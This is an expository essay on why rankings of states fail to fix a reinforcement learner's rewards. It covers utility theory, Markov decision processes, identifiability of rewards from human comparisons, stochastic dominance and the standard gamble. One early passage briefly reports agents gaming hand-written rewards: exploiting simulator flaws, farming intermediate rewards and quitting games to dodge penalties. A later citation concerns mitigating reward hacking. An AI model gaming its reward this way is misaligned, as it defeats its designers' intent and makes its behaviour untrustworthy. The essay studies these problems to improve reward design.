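# Learning from rankings: why ordinal preferences over states give no reward for each state, and how reward learning has to change

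## Rankings, utilities and rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training a system, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. After each step the agent receives a number, its reward, and it learns by trial and error to behave in ways that produce a large total. Somebody has to supply the reward. In chess it can be based mostly on the rules, which determine who has won. Nobody has a formula for success for a household robot or a chatbot that writes poems, so engineers often show a person two pieces of behaviour, ask which is better, and train the agent on the answers.

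An answer of that kind is a preference, but the usual sort of learning system needs a number. How hard it is to convert the preference into a number depends on how much numerical information a preference contains. Economists and philosophers studied that question long before anyone trained an agent.

### Ordinal preferences

An ordinal preference is a ranking of options that gives their order but not how much better one is than another. Suppose a parcel arrives today in state of the world A, tomorrow in B and never in C, and a person prefers A to B and B to C. The ranking does not show whether this person minds a day's delay only slightly or almost as much as never getting the parcel.

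A utility function assigns a number to each option. It represents a ranking if one option has at least as high a number as another exactly when the person finds it at least as good. For a finite set of options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out, such a function exists if and only if the ranking meets two conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person finds one at least as good as the other. If this holds in both directions, she is indifferent between them.
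- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C.

No utility function can represent cyclic preferences, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need numbers with $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$. The standard argument that a rational person avoids such cycles is the money pump. Someone with cyclic preferences who starts with C would pay a little each time to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, and would end up with C again and less money. Completeness is harder to defend when the options differ in kind. The encyclopedia's example compares two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone may have no view about that pair, which is different from being indifferent.

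(With infinitely many options the two conditions are no longer enough. A person who ranks bundles by the amount of one good, and looks at a second good only to break ties, meets both conditions, yet no utility function represents her ranking. Theorists usually add a continuity condition to exclude such cases.)

The ranking of A, B and C meets both conditions, so numbers can represent it. In fact a great many sets of numbers can. Here are two:

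| State | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Both scales put A above B and B above C, as does (1000, 2, −7), and the ranking gives no reason to favour any of the three. An order-preserving transformation changes the numbers without changing the ranking. Applying one to a utility function gives another that represents the same ordinal preference equally well, so the numbers carry no information beyond their order.

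### Cardinal utility and lotteries

A cardinal utility is a numerical scale on which the relative sizes of differences between options are meaningful. Temperature in Celsius is a familiar scale of this type. Its zero and its unit are conventions, but the gap between 10 and 30 degrees really is twice the gap between 10 and 20, and it stays twice as large in Fahrenheit. The changes that keep such facts intact are the positive affine transformations, which multiply every number by the same positive constant $a$ and add the same constant $b$ to all:

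$$u'(x) = a\,u(x) + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

No transformation of this form turns (3, 2, 0) into (5, 2, 0). C has 0 on both scales, so $b$ must be 0. B has 2 on both, so $a$ must be 1, and then A would have to stay at 3. The two scales are equivalent as ordinal scales but describe different people as cardinal scales. The improvement from C to B is twice the improvement from B to A on the first scale, but only two thirds as large on the second.

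To tell these people apart one needs more than their ranking of the three states. The best-known source of extra information is preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a stated probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that four conditions on such preferences are enough to yield a cardinal scale:

- Completeness, now for any two lotteries.
- Transitivity, likewise.
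- Continuity: if a person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability $p$ at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise.
- Independence: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

A person who meets all four has a utility function $u$ such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a lottery $L$ is the average of the utilities of its outcomes $x_i$, weighted by their probabilities $p_i$:

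$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

The converse holds too: anyone who maximises the expectation of some $u$ meets the four conditions.

With three states, the construction starts by giving C the number 0 and A the number 1. By continuity, for some probability $p$ the person is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, so $p$ becomes B's number. In any lottery with probabilities $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$, independence means she is indifferent to replacing the prize B with this lottery over A and C. The only prizes are then A and C, and the chance of A is $q_A + q_B\,p$, which is the expected utility of the original lottery. Between two lotteries over A and C alone, she prefers the one with the better chance of A, so she ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

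The only arbitrary choices in this construction were the numbers for C and A. Starting from 0 and 3 instead gives B a utility of $3p$, and any scale built this way is a positive affine transformation of the first. Two people whose utilities for A, B and C are (3, 2, 0) and (5, 2, 0) rank the states identically, but the first is indifferent between B and a two-thirds chance of A with C otherwise, while for the second the chance is two fifths. The theorem yields more than a ranking of states because it also assumes preferences over lotteries, which determine $p$. A ranking of A, B and C alone shows only that $p$ lies between 0 and 1.

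Even this scale has no natural zero, so no option has an absolute utility. It also doesn't support comparisons between people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people can agree on every lottery although the options range from torment to bliss for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other. It is also disputed whether the scale measures strength of preference when there is no risk. A person who demands a high chance of A before giving up B may think B nearly as good as A, or she may just dislike gambling. According to *Expected utility* (2002), Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty meaningless in 1951, and Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing von Neumann-Morgenstern utility with the older notion of riskless utility. This objection matters less for an agent that acts under uncertainty, where the scale has to represent choices among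 risky prospects, than for anyone who wants to treat the numbers as amounts of welfare.

Economists moved roughly from cardinal to ordinal utility and back again. In the nineteenth century they mostly treated utility as a quantity they might some day measure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the 1900s that the theory of consumer choice did not need measurable utility, and John Hicks and Roy Allen worked out an ordinal theory of demand in 1934. Frank Ramsey had already pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about a person's utilities than the order of the outcomes does. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in his 1944 book with Morgenstern. The formal proof followed in the 1947 edition.

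### What a reinforcement learner needs

The standard setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent acts step by step. It has these parts:

- a set of states $s$ and a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s, a)$, which gives the number the agent receives for that step;
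- a distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a stretch cut from one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

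$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for about 0.86. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. One can also read $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses three functions to describe how good a policy is. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The advantage is the difference between them,

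$$\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s, a) = Q_\pi(s, a) - V_\pi(s),$$

or how much better an action is in a state than the policy's average there. If one averages the advantages over the policy's own actions, the result is zero. ("Value" in this sense is only a forecast of future reward and has nothing to do with moral values, although papers on training from human feedback use the word both ways.)

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rest on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For the best possible policy it reads

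$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a} \Big( R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{*}(s') \Big).$$

Here $V^{*}(s)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can reach from $s$. The first term in the brackets is the immediate reward. The sum averages the values of all possible next states $s'$, weighted by their probabilities, and $\gamma$ discounts that average because those states are one step ahead. The maximum picks the action with the largest total. An agent that knows $V^{*}$ and the transition probabilities can behave optimally by taking that action in every state.

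A small example from Murphy's overview illustrates the equation. Five cells lie in a column, and the episode ends in the top or the bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The agent can go up or down, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the cell just above the bottom one, going down is worth 1. One cell higher, in the middle of the column, it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and one cell higher still it is worth 0.81. In the middle cell, going up is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so its advantage under the best policy is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. With $\gamma = 1$, both moves from the middle cell would be worth 1, because the agent can still turn round and reach the goal later, so the values would not favour the shorter route.

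A policy and the transition probabilities together determine the probability of every possible trajectory, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over trajectories. The agent ranks these lotteries by expected return. Murphy describes this as an instance of maximising expected utility, with the return as the utility. The return therefore has to be a cardinal quantity, and so do the rewards that make it up.

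Applying a positive affine transformation to the utilities of whole trajectories never changes which actions are best, but applying one to the reward at each step sometimes does. Suppose an engineer replaces every reward $r$ with $ar + b$, where $a$ is positive. In a discounted task that never ends, each return $G$ becomes $aG + b/(1-\gamma)$. The added constant is the same for every trajectory and every advantage is multiplied by $a$, so the best actions stay the same. But if episodes can vary in length, the agent collects $b$ more times in longer episodes. A positive $b$ may then lead the agent to prolong an episode, and a negative one may lead it to finish early whatever the result.

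### Why train on comparisons

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list what tends to go wrong when designers write reward functions by hand. Agents have exploited flaws in a simulator, collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and quit a game early to avoid a penalty. Demonstrations are one alternative, but they require somebody who can perform the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that feedback on the agent's behaviour is much easier to give, and that the person giving it need not be good at the task.

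People could still give feedback as scores. The usual reason for asking for comparisons instead is that people find them easier to give. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert shows readers two short chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Most people could answer, perhaps with some hesitation, but far fewer could explain why one poem deserves a 7 and not a 6, or be confident that they would give it the same score next week.

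Formally, this setting is an MDP without a reward function, in which a person can compare trajectories or segments. Most systems infer a reward from these comparisons, commonly with the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the difference between two items' scores to how often people prefer one to the other. They then run ordinary reinforcement learning on the inferred reward.

Lambert writes that, in theory, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem justifies a designer's use of such numbers. He doubts that its assumptions hold for the people who label the data, since their preferences drift over time and depend on how an interface displays the options. Kaufmann and colleagues point to another assumption, usually left unstated, that the inferred reward leads to the same optimal policy as the person's true reward. In the parcel example, the person's ranking of A, B and C is consistent with both (3,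 2, 0) and (5, 2, 0), so the assumption is safe only in tasks where the two scales lead to the same optimal behaviour.

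## Checking whether a ranking of states is enough for the task

If an agent only has to find the state with the largest number, any scale with the right order will do. But a reinforcement learner also adds rewards along a trajectory, averages them over random outcomes and discounts later ones. With any of these operations, switching between the two scales for A, B and C can change which choice is best, even though both rank the states in the same order.

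### Adding, averaging and discounting

Suppose an agent orders one parcel at each step and chooses the supplier. As before, the parcel comes the same day in state A, a day late in state B and never in state C. The agent's rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0 on the first scale, and 5, 2 and 0 on the second.

With two orders, the supplier that gets the higher total reward can depend on the scale. Suppose one supplier delivers the first parcel the same day and loses the second (A then C), while another delivers both parcels a day late (B then B). Without discounting, the first scale gives 3 + 0 = 3 against 2 + 2 = 4, so the agent should use the slow supplier. The second scale gives 5 against 4, so the agent should use the one that loses parcels. The person ranked only single deliveries, so her ranking doesn't show which pair she would prefer.

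A single order is enough to show the problem with averaging. Suppose a third supplier delivers the same day half the time and otherwise not at all. Its expected reward is 1.5 on the first scale, which is worse than a guaranteed B at 2, but 2.5 on the second, which is better than B. Lecture slides from UC Berkeley contrast averaging with worst-case reasoning. Suppose one option yields 0 or 40 and another yields 20 or 30. An agent that judges each option by its worst outcome picks the second, and squaring all four numbers doesn't change its choice because they stay in the same order. An agent that averages over even chances initially prefers the second option, by 25 to 20, but after the squaring it prefers the first, by 800 to 650.

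With a discount factor of 0.5, we can compare two sequences, C then A and B then C. The agent reaches either the best state, A, after one step or the middle state, B, at once, and C is worth 0 on both scales. On the first scale, C then A is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and B then C is worth 2. On the second, C then A is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and B then C is still worth 2, so the better sequence depends on the scale.

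All three reversals depend on where B lies between C and A. Let $p$ be B's position on a scale that runs from 0 at C to 1 at A, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction. A little algebra gives the condition for each choice:

| First option | Second option | The first is better if |
|---|---|---|
| A then C | B then B | $p < 1/2$ |
| Even chance of A or C | B for certain | $p < 1/2$ |
| C then A, discounted | B then C, discounted | $p < \gamma$ |

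On the first scale $p$ is 2/3 and on the second it is 2/5, so these values fall on opposite sides of one half. But an engineer may not need the exact value of $p$. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting for A is better on both scales, and with 0.3, taking B at once is better on both. The choice of scale matters only when the threshold falls between the values of $p$ that the engineer considers possible.

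### What happens in the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation contains all three operations. Only the last step, where the agent picks the action with the largest total, needs just the order, and the totals it compares already depend on the scale.

Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, presents a two-state problem that can be solved by hand. In state 1, the agent can take action $a$, which gives a small reward and keeps it in state 1, or action $b$, which gives a big reward but sends it to state 2 half the time. State 2 gives no reward and returns the agent to state 1 at the next step. The discount factor is 0.5.

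An agent that always takes $a$ has a value in state 1 of $V(1) = R_{\text{small}} + 0.5\,V(1)$, which comes to $2R_{\text{small}}$. For an agent that always takes $b$, the equations are

$$V(1) = R_{\text{big}} + 0.5\,\big(0.5\,V(1) + 0.5\,V(2)\big), \qquad V(2) = 0.5\,V(1),$$

and they give $V(1) = 1.6\,R_{\text{big}}$. If the rewards are 2 for big, 1 for small and 0 for nothing, $b$ wins by 3.2 to 2. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, $a$ wins by 18 to 16. Action $a$ is better whenever the small reward exceeds four fifths of the big one, and the order of the rewards doesn't show whether it does.

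An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot solve these equations directly. Many algorithms instead learn from the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between what one step of experience suggests about a state's value and the agent's current estimate of it:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

If $\delta$ is positive, the step went better than the agent expected, so the agent raises its estimate for $s$. Many algorithms also make the action more likely in future. Both changes are larger when $\delta$ is larger.

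Suppose the episode ends after one parcel, so $V(s')$ is 0, and the agent has been using the supplier with an even chance of A or C. Its estimate $V(s)$ is then 1.5 on the first scale and 2.5 on the second. It tries the slow supplier and gets B, which has reward 2 on both scales. The error is +0.5 on the first scale, which makes the slow supplier more attractive, and −0.5 on the second, which makes it less attractive.

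In other cases, the ranking determines the sign of the error but not its size. An agent that expects C for certain and gets A has a positive error on any scale, but the error is 3 on the first scale and 5 on the second. The error for getting B instead of C is 2 on both scales, so the engineer can't make up for the change of scale by adjusting how fast the agent learns, which would multiply the effect of every error by the same amount. An order-preserving transformation can increase some errors and leave others unchanged, and this changes the averages towards which the agent's estimates move.

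Engineers who have only a ranking often choose numbers anyway, because the algorithm needs them. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, mentions a study of medical treatment that gave the patient's death a reward of −60. Everyone would agree that death ranks last, but the −60 also determines how much risk of death the agent will accept. An agent that maximises expected return would accept an extra one-in-ten chance of death for any certain benefit worth more than 6. The paper also gives an example from robot soccer, where a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is hard to say by how much.

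### Why more comparisons do not help

One might hope that the right numbers would emerge if people compared enough pairs. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that even unlimited comparisons can fail to provide them. Their first counterexample has one decision. A safe action always gives a reward of 0. A risky action wins 11 half the time and loses 10 half the time, and after either action nothing else happens. The risky action has an expected reward of

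$$0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0.5,$$

so it is the better choice.

A person now compares three one-step segments: the risky action followed by a win, the safe action, and the risky action followed by a loss. Knox and colleagues assume that she always prefers the segment with the larger sum of rewards and never makes a mistake. She therefore ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss third every time.

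Suppose a learning system infers that a win is worth 9. This reward function predicts all her answers correctly. The usual training method selects the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable, which gives no basis for choosing 11 over 9. But with 9 the expected reward of the risky action is −0.5, so an agent trained on the inferred reward plays safe when it should take the risk. In terms of $p$, the safe result lies 10/21 of the way from the loss to the win under the true rewards, which is just below a half, and 10/19 of the way under the inferred ones, which is just above.

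A reward function is identifiable from a type of data if unlimited data of that type would recover it, apart from differences that do not matter for the task. In this proof the task is to act optimally, so it is enough to recover any reward function with the same optimal policies. Even by this standard, noiseless comparisons of outcomes do not make the reward function identifiable. Knox and colleagues attribute this to the difference between ordinal and cardinal utility, because the agent has to choose between lotteries over outcomes and the person ranked only the outcomes themselves.

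This result depends on the answers being noiseless. If people sometimes choose the worse of two items, and do so more often when the two are close in value, then how often they choose each one can show how much better one is than the other.

The failure can also occur in a deterministic task, as a second counterexample from the same paper shows. An agent can leave a state directly or by a detour of two moves. The direct exit has a reward of −2. If every other move has a reward of −0.5, the detour totals −1 and is the better route. If every other move has a reward of −1.5, the detour totals −3 and the direct exit is better. In both cases, a person who compares single moves ranks the direct exit worst and the other moves equal. Knox and colleagues extend the construction to segments of any fixed length by making the detour longer.

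*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a general test. If two reward functions produce exactly the same data, a learner could end up with either. The data is therefore sufficient for a task if any two such reward functions also give the same result in the task. Most of the data sources the paper studies are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they provide only ordinal information, which is insufficient when the environment is stochastic, meaning chance affects what happens after an action.

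### Choices that a ranking does settle

A ranking of states is all the agent needs if each action has a certain outcome and only the final state counts. For example, a robot might pack a crate once for an owner who cares only about the finished arrangement, not how long the packing takes. The robot aims for the highest-ranked arrangement it can reach. If the ranking is written as numbers, changing them without changing their order doesn't change the robot's choice.

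When the robot is unsure what an action will lead to, a ranking of outcomes no longer settles every choice between actions. In an example from the University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, a robot fetches a drink and has enough charge to check only one place. The chance that nobody has made coffee may be 2%, 20% or 95%, and the robot may also risk damage on the way, so each action is a lottery over outcomes.

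A ranking of states is still enough for some tasks. The simplest have only two reward levels, zero and some positive $r$. Weng proves that replacing $r$ with any other positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it multiplies every expected return by the same factor. This holds even when outcomes are uncertain. Murphy's column of five cells is such a task, so a reward of 7 for reaching the bottom cell would lead to the same route as a reward of 1.

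A second paper, Weng's *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, extends the argument to more reward levels. If all trajectories have the same length, setting the best level to 1 and the worst to 0 does not change the optimal policies. Two levels then leave no unknown rewards, three leave one, four leave two, and so on. In chess, for example, if a player can only win or lose, she should maximise her chance of winning. Once draws are possible, someone has to decide how a certain draw compares with an even chance of winning or losing. The usual scoring of half a point for a draw makes the two equal.

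With three or more levels, a ranking can still settle a choice between lotteries if one of them first-order stochastically dominates the other. This means that for every outcome, the first lottery gives at least as high a probability of that outcome or something better. Here are two suppliers with different records:

| Probability of | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
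| C | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B or better | 0.8 | 0.7 |

X has a higher chance of A and a higher chance of B or better, so X dominates Y. Moving 0.1 of probability from C to B and 0.2 from B to A turns Y's record into X's, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C will welcome both moves. On the first scale, X has an expected utility of 2.1 against 1.7 for Y, and on the second it is 3.1 against 2.3.

No other scale with the same order could reverse the result. To see why, write the expected utility of a lottery as

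$$EU = u(C) + \big(u(B) - u(C)\big)\,P(B \text{ or better}) + \big(u(A) - u(B)\big)\,P(A).$$

The two differences in brackets are positive on every scale that preserves the ranking. Both probabilities are at least as high for a dominating lottery, so its expected utility cannot be lower, whatever the sizes of the differences.

The converse also holds, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stochastic Dominance* proves. If the first lottery is less likely than the second to reach some level, a utility function that rises almost entirely at that level gives the second lottery the higher expected utility. So when neither of two different lotteries dominates the other, some utility function favours the first and another favours the second.

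The even chance of A or C is more likely than a certain B to give A (0.5 against 0), but less likely to give B or better (0.5 against 1). Neither option dominates the other, which is why the two scales could rank them differently. The risky and safe actions in Knox and colleagues' proof have the same pattern.

### From single states to sequences

The same reasoning applies to collections and sequences of states. Suppose the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its states, without discounting. If the states of two equally long sequences can be paired so that each state in the first is at least as good as its partner in the second, the ranking guarantees that the first sequence is at least as good as the second. The ranking therefore gives only a partial order over sequences, which leaves some pairs undecided.

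With three states and two steps there are six combinations, ignoring the order of the steps: AA, AB, AC, BB, BC and CC. Under the ranking, AA comes first, AB second, BC fifth and CC last. The only undecided pair is AC and BB, the choice between the two suppliers in the adding example. The number of undecided pairs grows with the number of steps. With ten steps there are 66 combinations, and 495 of the 2,145 possible pairs, or about 23%, are undecided.

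Even these conclusions assume that the value of one state doesn't depend on the others. If one parcel contains a lamp and another its only bulb, receiving both is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and the pairing argument no longer works.

To compare policies, Weng replaces the simple count of states with the expected discounted number of times the agent receives each reward level. In his two-state problem, always taking $b$ yields the big reward 1.6 times by this count and nothing 0.4 times, while always taking $a$ yields the small reward twice. Always taking $b$ therefore gives more big rewards (1.6 to 0), but always taking $a$ gives more rewards that are small or better (2 to 1.6). Neither policy dominates, so the ranking is not enough to choose between them.

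The ranking could still rule out a bad option, such as a third action $c$ that gives only the small reward and sends the agent to state 2 as often as $b$ does. Always taking $c$ yields the small reward 1.6 times and nothing 0.4 times, so always taking $a$ and always taking $b$ both dominate it. An engineer can discard it without knowing the sizes of the rewards.

In practice, many policies tend to remain undominated. Weng therefore considers dominance too weak to use alone and adds further criteria to choose among the remaining policies.

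Sometimes the person cannot rank every pair of outcomes. Fürnkranz and colleagues allow for this when the agent has several goals, since one trajectory may be better on one goal and worse on another. They adapt dominance by comparing, for each trajectory, the policies' probabilities of producing that trajectory or one at least as good. Their example has four trajectories, with one best, one worst, and two in the middle that the person cannot compare. The first policy gives the best trajectory with probability 0.5, each middle one with 0.2, and the worst with 0.1. The second gives the best with probability 0.1, the two middle ones with 0.4 and 0.1, and the worst with 0.4. The first policy dominates on their definition because it has a higher chance of the best trajectory (0.5 against 0.1) and a higher chance of getting either the best or a given middle trajectory (0.7 against 0.5 for one middle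 trajectory and 0.2 for the other). To be sure that every utility function consistent with the partial ranking favors the first policy, one should also check the chance of avoiding the worst trajectory, which is 0.9 for the first policy and 0.6 for the second.

### Four questions to ask about a task

Before training on a ranking of states, a designer can ask four questions. If all the answers are no, the ranking is enough. If any answer is yes, the designer should check for dominance or for only two reward levels. If neither is present, the designer needs some information about the sizes of the differences in reward.

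- Is there chance? If an action can have several results, the ranking settles the choice only when one option gives at least as high a probability of every outcome or better.
- Does the agent accumulate several states? If so, compare how many states each option provides at every level or above. A few excellent states and many mediocre ones will often leave the question open.
- Does timing matter? A ranking doesn't show how long a better state is worth waiting for. Timing is harmless if the option with the better states also delivers them no later.
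- Must the agent trade gains in one situation for losses in another? Suppose it has to use one supplier for both books and medicines, perhaps because it cannot tell the orders apart. One supplier brings both a day late, and another brings books the same day but loses medicines. A ranking for books and another for medicines would be enough if the agent could choose a supplier for each. With a single supplier for both, the designer has to know whether faster books make up for lost medicines.

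## Choosing what the person compares

If a ranking of states is not enough, a designer can ask people to compare something else. Someone who can't say how much better one state is than another may still know whether she would rather have one parcel today and lose the next, or get both a day late. People can compare single states, trajectory segments, full trajectories, an agent's decisions or lotteries. Each answer only identifies the preferred option, but how much a learner can infer from it depends on what the options were.

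### Grouping the rewards that fit the same answers

The previous section gave the test that Skalse and colleagues apply to any type of data. In symbols, let $f(R)$ stand for all the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ for whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward, usually the set of optimal policies. Reward functions with the same $f(R)$ form a group, and the data is sufficient if every member of a group gives the same result:

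$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

For the ranking of A, B and C, the scales (3, 2, 0), (5, 2, 0) and all others with the same order belong to one group. The ranking is therefore enough to pick a state, but not to make every choice between lotteries.

In this framework, processing data never makes the groups of indistinguishable reward functions smaller, so if a type of data is too ambiguous for a task, anything computed from it is too. But combining two types of data can make the groups smaller if each type separates some reward functions that the other does not.

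### Ranking sequences

Suppose a person ranks pairs of deliveries, and the value of a pair is the sum of its two rewards, without discounting. If she prefers A then C to B then B, we have

$$r(A) + r(C) > 2\,r(B), \quad\text{so}\quad r(A) - r(B) > r(B) - r(C).$$

The gap from A to B is therefore larger than the gap from B to C. Her answer was only a ranking, but it contains information about magnitude because the options were sums. B's position between C and A, $p$, must be below one half, which rules out (3, 2, 0) but not (5, 2, 0).

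Longer sequences can narrow $p$ further. A person comparing $n$ late parcels with $k$ same-day parcels and $n-k$ lost ones prefers the late parcels exactly when $p > k/n$. Someone with $p = 2/3$ would choose ten late parcels over six same-day and four lost ones, but would choose seven same-day and three lost ones over ten late ones. Those two answers put $p$ between 0.6 and 0.7. If the person is indifferent, $p$ is exactly $k/n$. On the (3, 2, 0) scale, two same-day parcels and a lost one are worth 6, the same as three late ones. On the (5, 2, 0) scale, two same-day parcels and three lost ones are worth 10, the same as five late ones.

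(With discounting, preferring A then C to B then B shows only that the gap from A to B exceeds $\gamma$ times the gap from B to C. The learner then has to know the discount factor to interpret the answer.)

How much a ranking of sequences reveals also depends on which sequences the environment allows. Skalse and colleagues study a person who ranks all possible segments by return and never makes a mistake:

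$$\zeta_1 \preceq \zeta_2 \iff G(\zeta_1) \le G(\zeta_2),$$

where $\zeta$ is a segment and $G(\zeta)$ its return. They allow segments of any length, including an empty one with a return of zero, so the ranking also shows which rewards are positive, negative or zero. Beyond that, the size of the group varies from one environment to another.

In the most informative case, only positive multiples of the true reward remain. The paper's example has one state and two actions, and taking the second action once is exactly as good as taking the first action twice. This tie gives $R(a_2) = (1+\gamma)\,R(a_1)$, which fixes the ratio of the rewards. In the least informative case, every reward function with the same order and the same zeros as the true reward remains. In the paper's example of this case, the first move earns a positive reward and all later moves earn nothing, so any positive number for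 the first move gives the same ranking.

The choice between a safe and a risky action in the previous section is also uninformative. The episode ends after one step, so no sequence contains both a win and a loss, and the person never has to weigh one against the other.

### Ranking full trajectories

A full trajectory includes everything that happens, so the person doesn't have to guess what comes after the last frame. But the learner then sees only which trajectory the person prefers, and has to infer which steps made it better.

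Skalse and colleagues prove that at least three kinds of change to the reward preserve the noiseless order of full trajectories. These are multiplying the reward by a positive constant, changing it for steps the agent can never reach, and applying potential shaping, which moves reward between steps, in a form that changes the return of every trajectory from the start by the same amount. None of the three affects which policies are optimal from the start. In some environments other changes also preserve the order, and the paper leaves the exact set as an open problem. The example of the safe and risky actions shows that some of these other changes do affect which policies are optimal, since each segment in it is a full trajectory.

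*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of full trajectories because summed rewards over short segments predict human judgements poorly. The drawback is that comparing full trajectories makes credit assignment harder.

### Why mistakes can help

So far the person has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that she sometimes picks the worse option, and does so more often when the two are close in value. The usual model of this is Boltzmann noise, which is the Bradley-Terry model with returns as the scores:

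$$P(\zeta_2 \text{ preferred to } \zeta_1) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}}{e^{\beta G(\zeta_1)} + e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$, the two scales for the parcels lead to different frequencies:

| Choice | Scale (3, 2, 0) | Scale (5, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 95% |
| B over C | 88% | 88% |
| A over C | 95% | 99% |

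If she never made a mistake, every entry would be 100% and the two columns would be identical. So noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones. The learner can still recover the order by taking the majority choice for each pair, and the sizes of the majorities provide the extra information.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ is known, unlimited comparisons of segments with this noise determine the exact reward of every possible transition. The proof compares a single step with the empty segment. The log-odds of preferring the step are $\beta$ times its reward, so dividing them by $\beta$ gives the reward. Comparisons of full trajectories determine differences in return, but not a constant added to every return or how each return is divided among the steps.

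The mistakes help only because their frequency depends on the difference in value between the options. If the person pressed the wrong button one time in ten whatever the options, the learner could again infer only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise, and on having enough repetitions to measure each frequency.

It also relies on comparing segments of different lengths, while most practical systems show people segments of equal length. Knox and colleagues point out that if the person judges equal-length segments by undiscounted sums of rewards, adding the same constant to every reward raises both sums equally and doesn't change how often the person prefers each segment. Even unlimited noisy comparisons of these segments therefore can't determine the right constant, although, as we saw, the constant can lead an agent to prolong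 an episode or cut it short.

Single-step segments also give no information about the discount factor. Language model training usually uses such segments, with a whole reply as one step.

### The standard gamble

A more direct way to find $p$ is to ask about lotteries, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction. In the standard gamble, an interviewer offers a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability $q$ and C otherwise, and varies $q$ until the person is indifferent. If C is worth 0 and B is worth 2, as on both of our scales, A is then worth $2/q$. The scale is (3, 2, 0) if the person is indifferent at $q = 2/3$, and (5, 2, 0) if they are indifferent at $q = 0.4$.

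The interviewer can find this point with ordinary comparisons. Suppose the person's true value of $p$ is 2/3. At $q = 0.5$ she takes B, so the interviewer raises $q$ to 0.75. She now takes the lottery, so he tries 0.625, and she takes B again. After three answers, $p$ must lie between 0.625 and 0.75. Each answer halves the interval, and seven answers bring its width below 0.01. The first answer alone would have been enough to tell our two scales apart.

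In tasks with several steps, each lottery is over full trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences over all such lotteries determine the returns up to a positive affine transformation. Because a policy is a lottery over trajectories, these preferences are enough to rank every policy in the environment, but they don't determine how a return is divided among the steps.

The standard gamble and the ranking of sequences both measure $p$, but the first relies on the person averaging utilities over chance and the second on her adding rewards over time, so they may give different values. Someone who dislikes gambling might be indifferent between B and the lottery only at 0.8, yet regard three late parcels as just as good as two same-day parcels and a lost one, which implies that $p$ is 2/3. No set of rewards fits both answers if the agent adds rewards over time and averages them over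 chance, and a designer can discover this conflict only by asking both kinds of question.

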